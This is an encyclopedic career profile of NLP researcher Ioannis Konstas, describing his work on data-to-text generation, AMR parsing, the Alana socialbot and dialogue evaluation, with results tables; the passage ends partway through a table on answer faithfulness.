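# Ioannis Konstas: career and research from Edinburgh to Heriot-Watt University

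## Education and doctoral research at Edinburgh: turning database records into text

Ioannis (Yannis) Konstas is a researcher in natural language processing, the study of programs that read and write human language. He is a Reader, the British counterpart of an associate professor, at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. His Heriot-Watt profile describes natural language generation, the automatic production of text, as his long-standing interest. His newer interests include using large language models to detect gender-based violence, and how such models reason and hold knowledge. Before joining Heriot-Watt, he completed a doctorate and held a postdoctoral post at the University of Edinburgh, then held another post at the University of Washington in Seattle from 2015 to 2017. In Seattle he worked on neural networks that convert between sentences and graphs of their meaning.

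Konstas took his first degree, in computer science, at the Athens University of Economics and Business in 2007. According to Edinburgh Robotics' *Welcome to Dr Ioannis Konstas*, he took a master's in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh in 2008 and worked as a research assistant at the University of Glasgow in the same year. Two of his papers from 2009 are not closely related to his later doctoral topic. *User Simulations for Context-Sensitive Speech Recognition in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lemon and Konstas, 2009) is about simulated users, programs that stand in for a person talking to a machine. Oliver Lemon was later his colleague at Heriot-Watt. *On social networks and collaborative recommendation* (Konstas, Stathopoulos and Jose, 2009) examines what friendships and tags on the music site last.fm could contribute to recommending music. It has 517 citations in Scopus, a citation database.

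Konstas's Heriot-Watt profile dates his PhD to 2013, but the title page of his thesis, *Joint Models for Concept-to-text Generation*, is dated 2014. Mirella Lapata supervised the thesis, with Charles Sutton as second supervisor.

### From tables to sentences

Concept-to-text generation, also known as data-to-text generation, is the task of automatically producing text from non-linguistic input. For example, a system might turn a weather service's hourly tables of temperature, wind and cloud into a two-sentence forecast, which most readers would prefer to the tables. Summarisation differs in that its input is already text.

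Engineers traditionally split the job into a pipeline of three stages. Content planning picks the facts worth mentioning, which is called content selection, and puts them in order. Sentence planning groups the facts into sentences and chooses the main vocabulary. Surface realisation produces the final text. Konstas's model has no separate sentence planner, so in his work surface realisation covers the choice of words as well as their order. Environment Canada's forecast generator FOG followed the traditional pipeline, with an expert system laying out the document and a grammar written for weather language supplying the sentences. Such systems could come close to human writing, but they took a lot of work to adapt to a new subject. Much of the program had to be rebuilt, since rules for weather reports are of little use for describing museum exhibits.

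By 2010 several groups were learning parts of the pipeline from examples instead. In 2009 Percy Liang, Michael Jordan and Dan Klein published a model that matches stretches of an existing text to the database records they describe, but it does not generate text. In 2010 Gabor Angeli, Liang and Klein used those matches to build a full generator. Their system decides in separate steps which record to mention, which parts of it to include, and which template (a ready-made phrase with slots) to use. Domain-specific rules filter out bad templates. With this design, an early choice stands even when it leaves the later steps with nothing good to write.

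### One grammar for what to say and how to say it

Konstas and his supervisor proposed to make all these choices at once. They published a preliminary version in *Unsupervised Concept-to-text Generation with Hypergraphs* (Konstas and Lapata, 2012). In the full account, *A Global Model for Concept-to-Text Generation* (Konstas and Lapata, 2013), they rewrote the 2009 matching model as a probabilistic context-free grammar, which is a set of rewriting rules with a probability on each. Linguists use such grammars to break a sentence into noun phrases and verb phrases. Here the symbols stand for database records (such as the temperature between 6 am and 9 pm), the fields of each record (minimum, mean, maximum), and the words that express a field's value.

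| Rules | What the rule does | Probability on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the document | Always 1 |
| 2–3 | Go on to another record; rule 3 ends the chain there | Chance that this type of record follows the previous type, shared equally among records of the type |
| 4–5 | Go on to another field; rule 5 ends the chain there | Chance that this field follows the previous one |
| 6–7 | Stretch a field over several words; rule 7 ends the stretch | Chance of the word given the previous word, the record and the field |
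| 8 | Writes a word for a category such as "50–75% cloud" | Chance of the word given that value |
| 9 | Writes a number for a numerical value | Chance of each of six ways of rendering the number |

Rules 1 to 7 handle content selection, and rules 8 and 9 handle surface realisation. None of them is specific to weather, football or aeroplanes, so they fit any database built from records and fields.

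In one example, the database for a forecast holds a temperature record (minimum 9, mean 15, maximum 21), some wind records, and two cloud-cover records (25–50% for the early morning and 50–75% for the hours after it). The human-written text begins "Cloudy, with temperatures between 10 and 20 degrees." Rule 1 opens the document and rule 2 moves to a cloud-cover record. At this step the two cloud-cover records are equally probable. Rule 8 then favours the second, because a value of 50–75% is more likely to yield the word "Cloudy"; if the text had begun "Mostly sunny", the first record would have fit better. The comma comes from a null field, which is used for words that correspond to nothing in the database.

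Rule 2 then applies again and moves to the temperature record, where rule 4 selects the minimum field and then the maximum. Repeated use of rule 6 extends the minimum field over "with temperatures between 10" and the maximum field over "and 20". Another null field produces "degrees" and the full stop. The database values are 9 and 21, but the text can contain 10 and 20 because rule 9 allows a number to appear unchanged, rounded up or down to a multiple of five, rounded to the nearest multiple of five, or shifted up or down by an unexplained amount.

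The grammar also permits other derivations of the same sentence. In one, the null field produces "with temperatures", the minimum produces "between 10", and the maximum produces "and 20 degrees." The probabilities determine which derivation is chosen, and they have to come from data.

### Training and decoding

To train their model, Konstas and Lapata needed only databases paired with texts, without annotations showing which words described which record. They used expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden, and began with every option equally probable. The first step goes through the possible derivations of each training text, weights each by its current probability, and adds up how often each rule occurs. The second step turns those counts into new probabilities. The two steps were repeated until the probabilities settled, which took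 15 rounds on average.

The method can find the matches unaided because real pairings recur over thousands of forecasts much more often than accidental ones. In the model trained on the weather data, temperature was the most likely topic to follow cloud cover, and the most likely words for a cloud cover of 0–25% included "clear" and "sunny".

An ordinary parser receives a sentence and looks for the most probable tree for it. To generate text, the program uses the same grammar but has to find the words and the tree together. A linear regression first predicts the length of the text from the records and fields in the database. The decoder, a modified version of the classic CYK parsing algorithm, then fills each word position with candidates and combines small spans into larger ones until a single tree covers the document.

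Keeping only the best candidate at each point gives very poor results. One forecast opened with "Near 46." five times in a row. The grammar encodes very little about fluency beyond which word tends to follow which, so the decoder keeps a list of the *k* best partial texts at every node and rescores them with two other models. One is a language model, which for weather and air travel gives the probability of each word given the two before it. The other is a dependency model that Klein and Christopher Manning devised in 2004. It learns which words attach to which without hand-annotated trees. In "Show me the flights from Milwaukee to Phoenix on Saturday", it can link "flights" to "on", which are too far apart for a three-word window.

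In symbols, with *d* for the database, *g* for the text and *h* for the hidden structure of records and fields, the decoder looks for the pair (*g*, *h*) that maximises

p(*g*) × p(*g*, *h* | *d*).

The first factor is a weighted average of the language model and the dependency model, with the weights tuned on held-out data. The second comes from the grammar. An exact search would take far too long, so the decoder discards unpromising combinations as it goes and may miss the best text.

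### How it compared with its rivals

Konstas and Lapata scored the output with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100. BLEU measures what share of the single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences in a system's text also occur in a human reference text. The score is the geometric average of these four shares, with a penalty if the text is shorter than the reference. Because the score depends on shared wording, a good paraphrase can score badly.

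They tested on three sets of data. The weather set had 29,528 forecasts for American cities, each with an average of 36 records, about six of which were mentioned in the human-written text. The air travel set consisted of spoken requests to an imaginary flight-booking system. The football set was commentary on matches between robots, in sentences of about six words. In the football column below, every system received the correct records in advance, to allow comparison with earlier work.

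| System (BLEU) | Weather | Air travel | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, single best candidate | 8.64 | 11.85 | 10.79 |
| Grammar, *k* best, language model | 33.70 | 29.30 | 30.90 |
| Grammar, *k* best, language and dependency models | 34.18 | 30.37 | 29.73 |
| Angeli and colleagues | 38.40 | 28.70 | 28.70 |
| Kim and Mooney | – | – | 47.27 |

Most of the improvement came from keeping more than one candidate and rescoring them. The dependency model helped a little on weather and air travel but not on football, where the sentences are probably too short to contain useful long-range links.

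On weather, the system of Angeli and colleagues was ahead by about four points. Konstas and Lapata attributed this to its templates, since a program that reuses phrases from real forecasts will share more wording with a real forecast than one that composes word by word. Human ratings give that explanation some support. Konstas and Lapata recruited 305 people through an online labour market to rate texts from one to five for fluency and for semantic correctness, meaning agreement with the database. On weather, the grammar scored 3.89 for fluency and 3.54 for correctness, while the Angeli system scored 3.82 and 3.72. Neither difference was statistically significant. Human forecasts scored 4.01 and 3.58. However, the sample had only twelve databases per topic, so the study could easily have missed a modest real difference.

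On air travel, by contrast, the raters agreed with BLEU, scoring the grammar 3.82 for correctness and the rival 3.31, a significant difference. The rival's BLEU score is slightly uncertain. The journal article gives 28.70, the same figure as for football, but Konstas's thesis gives 26.77, so the journal figure may be a copying error. The grammar scores higher than either figure. More importantly, Konstas ran the rival on air travel without the extra template heuristics that its authors had used for weather and football. The result is therefore better evidence that the grammar adapts easily to a new subject than that it generates better text when both systems are tuned equally.

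On football commentary, the grammar scored roughly 30, well below the 47.27 of Joohyun Kim and Raymond Mooney's 2010 system, though that system used considerably more supervision in training and an additional step to reorder its output. Raters also judged the grammar's commentary less correct than the human version, at 3.55 against 3.97.

The model needed no hand-written rules for the subject and no manual alignments between text and data. Adapting it to a new subject required a database, a collection of matching texts, retrained probabilities, a language model and some tuning. For weather, 5,000 training examples were enough to produce reasonable output, and adding up to 20,000 more improved it very little.

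It lost most visibly in content selection. In one forecast the program wrote "A chance of showers" but left out the percentage because it had skipped the record containing it. Rule 2 links each record only to the one before it, so once the text has covered cloud, temperature and wind, nothing in the grammar connects the end of the forecast to the rain at its beginning.

### Planning the whole document

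Konstas addressed this fault in his thesis by replacing the record-to-record rules with rules that lay out a document as a sequence of sentences, and each sentence as a sequence of record types. The number of possible sequences is enormous, so he kept only those that appeared in the training data, which left 663 rules for weather. Some of the resulting plans begin with the chance of rain and end with the probability of precipitation, however many records come between them.

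For weather forecasts, BLEU rose from 34.18 to 36.41, and raters' coherence scores rose from 3.56 to 4.00, about level with human forecasts at 4.02. A further version reached a BLEU score of 39.00, slightly above Angeli and colleagues on their system's best subject, but it extracted its plans from cleaner alignments that depended on hand-crafted heuristics. Relying on these heuristics reduced the independence that was the method's main attraction. Angeli and colleagues' system still scored higher on METEOR, a second automatic score that also accepts synonyms, by 60.50 to 58.55. On a fourth subject, a set of 128 Windows troubleshooting guides where the order of steps matters a great deal, planning without the heuristics raised BLEU from 39.03 to 41.73, compared with 32.21 for Angeli and colleagues.

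In the last experiment in the thesis, which covered only air travel, Konstas retrained the model to rerank its candidates using features such as which fields tend to occur together. The BLEU score barely changed, at 30.62, but in new ratings the texts scored 4.04 for correctness, about the same as the human originals at 4.02. Konstas left longer texts for later because the training algorithm was too slow for them.

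He stayed at Edinburgh as a postdoctoral researcher with Frank Keller and Lapata, and turned from producing sentences to analysing them. In 2014 the three of them and Vera Demberg published a method for incremental semantic role labelling, which works out who did what to whom word by word, before the sentence is complete. In 2015 he and Keller reported that these role labels improve incremental parsing, the word-by-word recovery of a sentence's grammatical structure.

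## Postdoctoral work at the University of Washington: sentences and meaning graphs

According to Edinburgh Robotics, Konstas worked with Luke Zettlemoyer at the University of Washington. Yejin Choi co-wrote two of the four papers discussed below. Konstas moved from the grammar of his thesis to neural networks, which need no hand-written rules but usually need many more examples to learn from. Much of the Washington work was about getting those examples or about what can go wrong in them.

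### What a meaning graph records

Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) records who did what to whom in a sentence as a graph. The nodes are concepts, such as events and people, and the labelled edges are the relations between them. Konstas, Iyer and colleagues (2017) use the example "Obama was elected and his voters celebrated" in *Neural AMR*. The top node of its graph is "and", which joins an electing event to a celebrating event. Edges link the electing to Obama and the celebrating to the voters. The word "his" has no node of its own and is represented by a possessive edge between the voters and Obama.

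The graph leaves out many details of a sentence. Mansouri (2025) points out in *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation* that "John eats" and "John is eating" have the same graph, as do the active and passive versions of a sentence.

Parsing turns a sentence into its graph, and generation turns a graph into a sentence. Generation from AMR is narrower than the task in Konstas's thesis. The graph holds everything the sentence should express, so the program does only surface realisation, not content selection. It still has to supply what AMR omits, such as tense and whether a noun is singular or plural.

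The standard score for parsers is SMATCH, which treats each graph as a list of triples. A triple either names a node (this node is a dog) or states a relation between two nodes (the dog did the chasing). The scoring program pairs up the nodes of the parser's graph with those of a human annotator's graph so that as many triples as possible agree. Precision *P* is the share of the parser's triples that match, recall *R* is the share of the annotator's triples that match, and the score is

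SMATCH = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

usually multiplied by 100. In Mansouri's example, the correct graph is for "The dog chased the ball" and the parser's graph has a canine chasing a toy. Three of the five triples match on each side, so the score is 60. "Canine" earns nothing for being a synonym. An exact search for the best pairing is impractical, so the program makes small improvements from several starting points and keeps the best result, as *Word Alignment-Based Evaluation of Uniform Meaning Representations* (2026) explains.

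### Too few graphs, in the wrong shape

By 2016 sequence-to-sequence models, neural networks that take one string of tokens and produce another, worked well for machine translation but poorly for AMR. Two earlier attempts at parsing with them had scored 43.0 and 52.0, while the best parsers of other kinds scored about 67.

One obstacle was a shortage of training data. Annotating sentences with graphs is expensive, and the corpus that Konstas and his co-authors used had only 16,833 training pairs. The other obstacle was the structure of the graphs, which have no first or last token and in which a node can have several parents, as the Obama node does in the example.

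Their network was a standard translation model. An encoder reads the input in both directions and produces a list of numbers for each token. A decoder then writes the output one token at a time. At each step, it weights the input tokens by their relevance to the next word, a mechanism called attention. When the decoder has no suitable word, it can copy a token from the input. They trained separate networks of this design for parsing and generation. The new parts of the work were how they prepared the graphs and trained the networks.

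The preparation had three steps, which Konstas and colleagues illustrate with "US officials held an expert group meeting in January 2002 in New York."

In AMR's written notation, every node has a variable name so that later mentions can point back to it. To simplify the graph, the researchers deleted the variables and repeated the concept's name at each mention. The resulting string no longer shows whether two mentions of "person" refer to the same person. They accepted this loss of information, reasoning that context often makes up for it.

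Names, dates and numbers made up only 9.6% of the words in the training sentences but 31.2% of the vocabulary, and most occurred fewer than five times, too rarely for a network to learn much about them. The researchers therefore replaced them with placeholders. In the example, "US" becomes loc_0, "New York" becomes loc_1, and the month and year become month_0 and year_0, with matching placeholders in the graph. The program records what each placeholder stood for and restores the original words at the end. For generation, the researchers also merged AMR's more than 140 types of named thing into four: person, location, organisation and miscellaneous.

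To write the graph as a string, the program starts at the top node and follows each branch to its end before taking the next one. Brackets show what belongs to each branch. The graph for "expert group meeting" becomes "meet :ARG0 ( person :ARG1-of expert :ARG2-of group )".

### Paired training

Preparing the graphs made them easier to learn from, but there were still only 16,833 of them. To get more, the researchers used their own parser to annotate Gigaword, a large archive of news text that had no AMR annotation.

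1. Train a parser on the human-annotated pairs.
2. Use it to parse 200,000 news sentences.
3. Train a parser on those machine-made graphs, then fine-tune it (continue its training) on the human-annotated pairs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with 2 million new sentences, and again with 20 million.
5. Use the best parser to label news sentences for the generator. Train the generator on these first, then fine-tune it on the human-annotated pairs.

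| Extra news sentences | Parsing (SMATCH) | Generation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 22.0 |
| 200,000 | 59.3 | 27.4 |
| 2 million | 61.9 | 32.3 |
| 20 million | 62.1 | 33.8 |

Parsing gained 6.6 points, nearly all from the first two rounds. Generation gained 11.8 and was still improving at 20 million sentences. Generation likely gained more because its training targets in the news text were sentences written by people, and only the input graphs could contain the parser's mistakes. The parser was trained to reproduce those machine-made graphs, including the mistakes.

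The generation result was the best anyone had reported. The strongest earlier system, by Nima Pourdamghani and colleagues, had scored 26.9, but it was trained on an older release of the corpus. When Konstas and his co-authors fine-tuned on that release, using 2 million news sentences, they scored 29.7, so their lead on the same release was 2.8 points. More text does not explain the lead, since the rival generators all used language models built from the whole of Gigaword.

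In parsing, the new system scored ten points higher than the best earlier sequence-to-sequence parser, but lower than parsers that drew on external resources such as WordNet (a database of word meanings) or separately trained grammatical parsers. The best three of those scored 67.1, 67.0 and 66.5. The method's advantage was that it needed little beyond raw text and a program for spotting names.

### Which parts mattered

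The researchers removed the preparation steps one after another and scored the results on the development set, the part of the corpus reserved for tuning. Without brackets, the generator's BLEU score fell from 21.8 to 19.7. Without the four merged name types as well, it was 19.5, and without any placeholders it was 18.7. The parser depended far more on placeholders. Without them, its SMATCH score fell from 57.4 to 32.0, mostly because precision dropped from 54.9 to 22.7. Recall fell only from 60.0 to 54.2, so the parser still found much of the right content but included far more wrong content with it.

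Konstas and colleagues also tested whether the order of the branches matters. Pourdamghani's system had relied on arranging the graph to resemble the word order of the sentence. The new generator scored 21.7 BLEU with the branches in the order the human annotators had written them, 20.8 with one random order applied to every graph, and 20.3 with a fresh random order for each graph. The network performed nearly as well with arbitrary orders as with a consistent one, which resolved much of the concern about the graph's shape.

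The human order had a small advantage because it leaked information about the order of the words in the sentence. Some pairs of branches always came in the same order, but where the order varied, it matched the word order 70.3% of the time. Annotators had apparently tended to write down the graph as they read the sentence, which gave the generator information that a graph produced by, say, a dialogue system would not contain. The headline BLEU scores use the human order, for comparison with earlier work, so they are probably slightly inflated.

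Finally, the researchers checked 50 generated sentences by hand. Omitted content was the most common error, at 29%, followed by clumsy or ungrammatical wording at 23%. Faulty placeholders, rare words and phrases attached to the wrong thing each accounted for 12 to 14%. In one output, the generator left the terrorists out of a sentence about stopping terrorists, and "the influenza virus" became "the influenza". Another graph described evidence as unimpeachable and irrefutable, but the generator applied both words to some equipment and wrote that "it is not impeach , but it is not refutes". Konstas's doctoral grammar had also tended to omit content, but its task included choosing what to mention, which this generator's did not. BLEU gives little indication of whether a missing word was important.

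### AMR parsing since 2017

A score of 62.1 would now be poor. Researchers replaced the type of network used in 2017 with transformers, the design behind today's language models, and started from models already trained on large amounts of English text. Mansouri describes SPRING, a 2021 system built on one such model, BART. SPRING still writes the graph as a string, branch by branch, but it uses special tokens for the variables that *Neural AMR* discarded, so it can track repeated mentions. A later parser, LeakDistill, reached 84.6 SMATCH on AMR 3.0, the current release of the corpus.

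In *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (October 2026), Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues ran six specialised parsers on the same release. SPRING did best with 84.5, and the weakest scored 76.9. These figures are not strictly comparable with those from 2017, because the test sentences are different and the training set has grown to 55,635 pairs. But these differences can't fully explain a gap of more than 20 points.

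General-purpose language models can parse sentences into AMR after fine-tuning. Ho (2025), in *Evaluation of Finetuned Large Language Models in Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing*, fine-tuned a small, 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model that scored 80.4. Without AMR training, the two models Kumar and colleagues tried, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-14B, scored about 12 and 9. Both are fairly small open models, so their scores are weak evidence of what the largest models could do.

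### Code, databases and story endings

Srinivasan Iyer, second author of *Neural AMR*, was first author of two other Washington papers, with Konstas second and Zettlemoyer last. The earlier one, *Summarizing Source Code using a Neural Attention Model* (2016), presents a network trained to describe short pieces of code in English. Each example paired the title of a question on StackOverflow, a programming help site, with the code in the accepted answer. After a classifier had removed uninformative titles, 66,015 pairs remained for the language C# and 32,337 for SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

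The model chooses content through attention and writes the words in the same pass. The paper contrasts this with the "expensive approximate decoding algorithm" of Konstas's doctoral work. The model scored 20.5 BLEU on C# and 18.4 on SQL, ahead of the three systems it was compared with. Human judges found its summaries fluent (about 4.5 out of 5) but only moderately informative (2.83 for C# and 3.12 for SQL). In a hand check, 37% of outputs were correct and 26% had information missing. One SQL query added up values and then joined the results into a string, but the summary mentioned only the sum. Konstas later returned to code in tests of how well language models understand it.

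The second paper went in the other direction, from English questions to SQL. In *Learning a Neural Semantic Parser from User Feedback*, Iyer, Konstas and colleagues (2017) wanted a database interface that could start with no real training questions and improve with use. They filled in 22 question templates and paraphrased the results to make 1,746 artificial examples, trained a sequence-to-sequence model on them, and put it online as a search tool for academic papers. Users marked each answer right or wrong. The researchers added questions whose answers were marked right directly to the training set, hired a programmer to write the correct SQL for the others, and then retrained the model. Using SQL made this affordable because many programmers know it, while few people can annotate in the specialised notations that earlier systems used.

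The researchers ran three stages, each with ten new users, all computer science graduate students. The share of questions answered correctly rose from 25% to 53.7% and then 63.5%. The trial was small and relied on the users' own judgements, but these seem to have been good enough. In the last stage, users rejected 6.1% of the correct queries and accepted 6.3% of the incorrect ones.

The Story Cloze study examined data that other people had collected. In the Story Cloze task, a program reads the first four sentences of a story and chooses the right ending from two options. The task's designers meant it to test commonsense understanding. They had the same person write both endings for each story so that personal style could not reveal the answer, and they checked that nine simple methods did no better than chance.

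*The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017), on which Konstas was third of six authors, presents a simple classifier that picks the right ending for a story without using the story itself. It uses only features of the endings: their length, short sequences of words and parts of speech, and four-character sequences. It was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 67.7% for a neural language model that used the story. Combining the classifier with the language model raised accuracy to 75.2%, a record at the time, while people scored 100%.

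The cues came from the instructions. People asked to write a wrong ending wrote slightly shorter sentences, used fewer pronouns, more often began with a character's name, and chose more negative words such as "hates". Right endings had more adjectives and used "and" more often. Having one author write both endings did not prevent these differences, because the same person writes differently when asked for something that makes no sense.

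A score in the low seventies on the benchmark was therefore no evidence that a program had understood a story, though the study did not test whether other systems with such scores were using style. Zheng Cai, Lifu Tu and Kevin Gimpel, working at the same time, got 72.5% from endings alone, so the result did not depend on one classifier. Schwartz and colleagues also tried their classifier on COPA, an older commonsense test whose writers had been told to be brief and to avoid names and slang. There it scored 53.2%, close to guessing. COPA is much smaller, which may account for some of the drop, but the result suggests that careful instructions can remove much of the problem.

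## Heriot-Watt University: the Alana socialbot and research on dialogue

After Seattle, Konstas returned to Edinburgh as an assistant professor at Heriot-Watt. An undated Edinburgh Centre for Robotics profile, *Dr. Ioannis Konstas*, also lists him as Head of Machine Learning at the company Alana AI and as leader of two grants on summarising news. He was publishing from Heriot-Watt's Interaction Lab by 2018, and a paper from May 2023 gives Alana AI as his affiliation. He has since become a Reader, and according to his Heriot-Watt profile he co-leads the theme on safe and secure AI for robotics at the National Robotarium, a robotics centre in Edinburgh.

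The company shares its name with Alana, a socialbot (a program built for open-ended conversation) that Heriot-Watt entered in an Amazon competition.

### The Alexa Prize

The Alexa Prize gave university teams a large number of real users, which they rarely have. Hakkani-Tür (2018) describes the competition in *Introduction to Alexa Prize 2018 Proceedings*. Users who said "Alexa, let's chat" to an Amazon device reached one of eight competing socialbots at random. Amazon's software turned their speech into text, the socialbot replied in text, and the device read the reply aloud. Afterwards the user could give a rating from one to five stars. The semi-finals ran from 2 July to 15 August 2018. The two socialbots with the best ratings went through to the final, and Amazon chose a third on wider criteria, including the accuracy of the socialbot's replies and the scientific merit of the team's paper.

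Heriot-Watt had also competed in 2017, with Verena Rieser and Oliver Lemon (Konstas's co-author in 2009) as faculty advisors, and Amazon lists that team in third place. The paper on the 2017 system has nine authors, and Konstas is not one of them. In August 2018 Heriot-Watt University announced that a team of seven PhD students and four faculty advisors had reached the final again, but it did not name the advisors, so it is unclear whether Konstas was one of them. *Alana v2* (Cercas Curry, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2018) describes that year's system and lists Konstas ninth of eleven authors. It does not specify what each author contributed, so his share of the work is unclear.

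### One turn through Alana

Alana is a collection of small bots, with a central program, the hub, that passes information between them. In the paper's example dialogue, one of the developers chats about books and then says "Let's talk about Tom Hardy".

The hub first sends the sentence and a record of the conversation so far to a language-understanding pipeline. One module restores capital letters, which makes names easier to spot. Another expands fragments into full sentences, for example when a user answers a question about reading with only a book's title. Other modules tag parts of speech, find names, classify sentiment, resolve who "he" or "she" refers to, and match the sentence against hand-written patterns to identify what the user probably wants.

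The pipeline also has to connect the name to an entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, works and places. A program called an entity linker proposes candidates, each with a confidence score. Filters then remove candidates that don't fit the current topic, come from an unlikely grammatical position in the sentence, or score too low. Here two candidates remain, the actor Tom Hardy and the novelist Thomas Hardy, so Alana asks which one the user means and describes each in a few words from Wikidata. The developer picks the novelist. With the name settled, the hub returns to the point before the question.

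Every bot receives the annotated turn, and those that can answer send back a reply. Persona uses hand-written patterns to answer questions about Alana, and Eliza uses similar patterns to give generic replies that invite the user to say more. Other bots retrieve text from Wikipedia, news sites or Reddit. The ontology bot, new in 2018, uses Wikidata to offer trivia or to suggest a related film, book or musician. Machine learning has a supporting role. For example, a small neural network, built using about 1,900 labelled replies, screens out unsuitable replies from the Wikipedia bot.

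The hub chooses among the replies by a hand-set order of priority. The bot that handles abuse comes first, followed by the bots for jokes and facts and for weather, then Persona, the ontology bot, the bots for Reddit, news and Wikipedia, and Amazon's question-answering service. Eliza and a "coherence bot" reply when the others can't. A bot in the middle of a longer exchange, such as reading out a news story, can reserve the next turn.

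For Hardy, the ontology bot replies that he was an architect before he became a full-time writer. To keep the conversation moving, the hub then adds a question from the coherence bot, in this case "Who is a movie hero that you like to watch?", followed by a mention of Han Solo. Alana therefore changes the subject abruptly after one sentence about Hardy, despite the work needed to identify the right one. Konstas returned to this problem in 2021, when he, Rieser and two colleagues published a collection of human-written sentences that bridge two topics and adapted text generators to write such sentences.

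### Ratings and ablations

Alana averaged 3.4 stars over the semi-finals. The average for all eight socialbots was 3.2, according to Amazon's *2018 Alexa Prize winner is the University of California Davis* (2018). Alana's conversations averaged 11.3 turns and a little over two minutes, though one in ten lasted more than nine minutes. In the final it came third and won $50,000, behind Gunrock from the University of California, Davis, and Alquist from the Czech Technical University in Prague. The judges gave Gunrock a winning score of 3.1, and its conversations lasted just under ten minutes. Nobody won the separate $1 million grant for a coherent 20-minute conversation rated 4.0 or higher.

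Cercas Curry and colleagues tested what the rule-based bots contributed by switching them off for about a week at a time. With every bot running, Alana averaged 3.56 stars over some 30,000 rated conversations. The average was 3.51 without Persona, 3.45 without Eliza and 3.41 without either, each based on 5,300 to 6,400 conversations.

Removing Eliza lowered the rating more than removing Persona. Other bots could handle many of Persona's questions, while Eliza was the main fallback for remarks like "I don't know". But the baseline is the team's average rating from the end of the 2017 contest, so the test compares different weeks and different users, and those differences could easily explain a gap of 0.05. The rebuilt 2018 system scored 3.4, lower than its predecessor on the same measure.

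The team evaluated the new bots by comparing conversations with and without them. Over one week in August, conversations with replies from the ontology bot scored 0.32 higher on average. On a single day, 200 conversations with Reddit replies averaged 3.52 and 147 without them averaged 3.21. Switching a bot off at random would have given stronger evidence, because a user who brings up a favourite film is more likely to get a reply from the ontology bot and would probably have enjoyed the conversation more anyway. The team concluded that every component measurably raised the ratings, but these comparisons are too weak to show that.

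The ratings were also noisy. They had a correlation of only 0.11 with both conversation length and the number of approving remarks, such as "that's pretty cool". Conversation length was more informative. It correlated at 0.67 with approving remarks, although it also correlated at 0.49 with disapproving ones. The team trained neural networks to rank candidate replies, and with enough data, a network trained on conversation length did better than one trained on ratings. The team had not yet put it into the live system by the semi-finals.

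The group later built EMMA, an agent that carries out household tasks in a simulated 3D environment, for another Alexa Prize contest. Konstas was sixth of nine authors on the 2023 paper on EMMA, which reported a record 36.81% success rate on a benchmark of tasks guided by dialogue.

### Making replies coherent without making them dull

Most of Alana's replies came from templates and retrieved text. In 2018, neural networks that composed their own replies tended to produce the most common word sequences in their training data, so they often answered "I don't know" whatever the user had said.

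*Better Conversations by Modeling, Filtering, and Optimizing for Coherence and Diversity* (Xu, Dušek and colleagues, 2018; Konstas was third of four authors) tackled this through both the training data and the network. The team took its data from film subtitles, using three turns as the context and the next turn as the reply. Many of these exchanges make little sense without the pictures and sound, and a network trained on them learns that replies need not relate closely to what came before.

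To find the better exchanges, the researchers needed a measure of coherence. They represented each word as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar surroundings. They then averaged the vectors in the context and in the reply, leaving out names, punctuation and very common words. With **x** and **y** for the two averages, the coherence of the pair is the cosine of the angle between them:

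C = cos(**x**, **y**).

A score near 1 means the context and the reply are about similar things. The researchers estimated the typical score at 0.25 and kept only pairs that scored at least 0.68. They drew 2 million training pairs from these and another 2 million from the unfiltered subtitles for comparison.

They also gave the network two extra inputs, a random one to encourage variety and a target value for coherence. A "context gate" controls how much each new word depends on the context and how much on the reply so far. In the version they designed, the weight on the context is

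k = λσ(c − c′),

where c is the target, c′ is the coherence of the words written so far, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and λ is a constant tuned on held-out data. If the reply is drifting away from the subject, c′ falls and the context gets more weight. They compared this with an older gate from machine translation, which is the one in the table below. The test exchanges here are all coherent ones.

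| Training data | Network | BLEU | Coherence | Distinct replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Standard | 0.86 | 0.284 | 29.4% |
| Unfiltered | With target and gate | 2.25 | 0.422 | 81.0% |
| Filtered | Standard | 3.84 | 0.803 | 88.7% |
| Filtered | With target and gate | 4.98 | 0.814 | 98.2% |

Filtering the data helped more than changing the network. The researchers' own gate did slightly better than the older one on unfiltered data, at 2.41 BLEU, but worse on filtered data, at 4.47. The gains were smaller on unfiltered test exchanges, where filtering raised the standard network's BLEU score from 1.32 to 1.79 and the new design had no significant lead among networks trained on filtered data. All the BLEU scores are very low, as expected when a remark can have many good replies and each output is compared with only one.

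Some of the replies are clearly better. When a character says he wanted an airplane, a baseline network answers "i wanted to know" and the new one answers "i wanted a helicopter". However, the coherence measure was used to select the data, train the network and score the results, so some of the improvement in coherence scores came from the design of the experiment. Repetitive replies also score well on this measure. The training pairs that scored above 0.9 tended to repeat the same words, as when "you're so selfish" is followed by "you've always been selfish". The new network once answered "are you crazy?" with "i'm crazy, i'm crazy." The researchers planned a study with human judges but had not yet run one.

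### Do people trust a system that echoes them?

Repeating someone's words can be useful in conversation because it shows what the listener has understood. In *The Dangers of trusting Stochastic Parrots*, Chiesurin, Dimakopoulos and colleagues (2023) examined whether repetition can also make people trust answers they shouldn't. Konstas was the last of seven authors, all listed under Alana AI.

The researchers used 205 dialogues in which people ask a series of questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. A baseline system, fine-tuned on data of this kind, retrieved passages and wrote short answers from them. The researchers compared its answers with those written by people and those from GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, which they tested with and without the retrieved passages.

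They counted an answer as grounded if its content appeared in the correct Wikipedia passage, and as faithful if it also answered the question and followed from the dialogue. If someone asks for the capital of Spain and the system says "Castellano", the answer may be grounded, because the word is in the passage, but it isn't faithful. Two annotators, one of them a co-author, judged 500 answers from each source. In a separate test, crowdworkers read the correct passage, compared an answer from the baseline with one from another source, and chose either answer, both or neither.

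| Source of answer | Question words repeated | Faithful | Chosen (baseline's share) | Unfaithful among those chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.7% | 57.8% | – | – |
| GPT-3 with passages | 37.0% | 39.6% | 70% (33%) | 48% |
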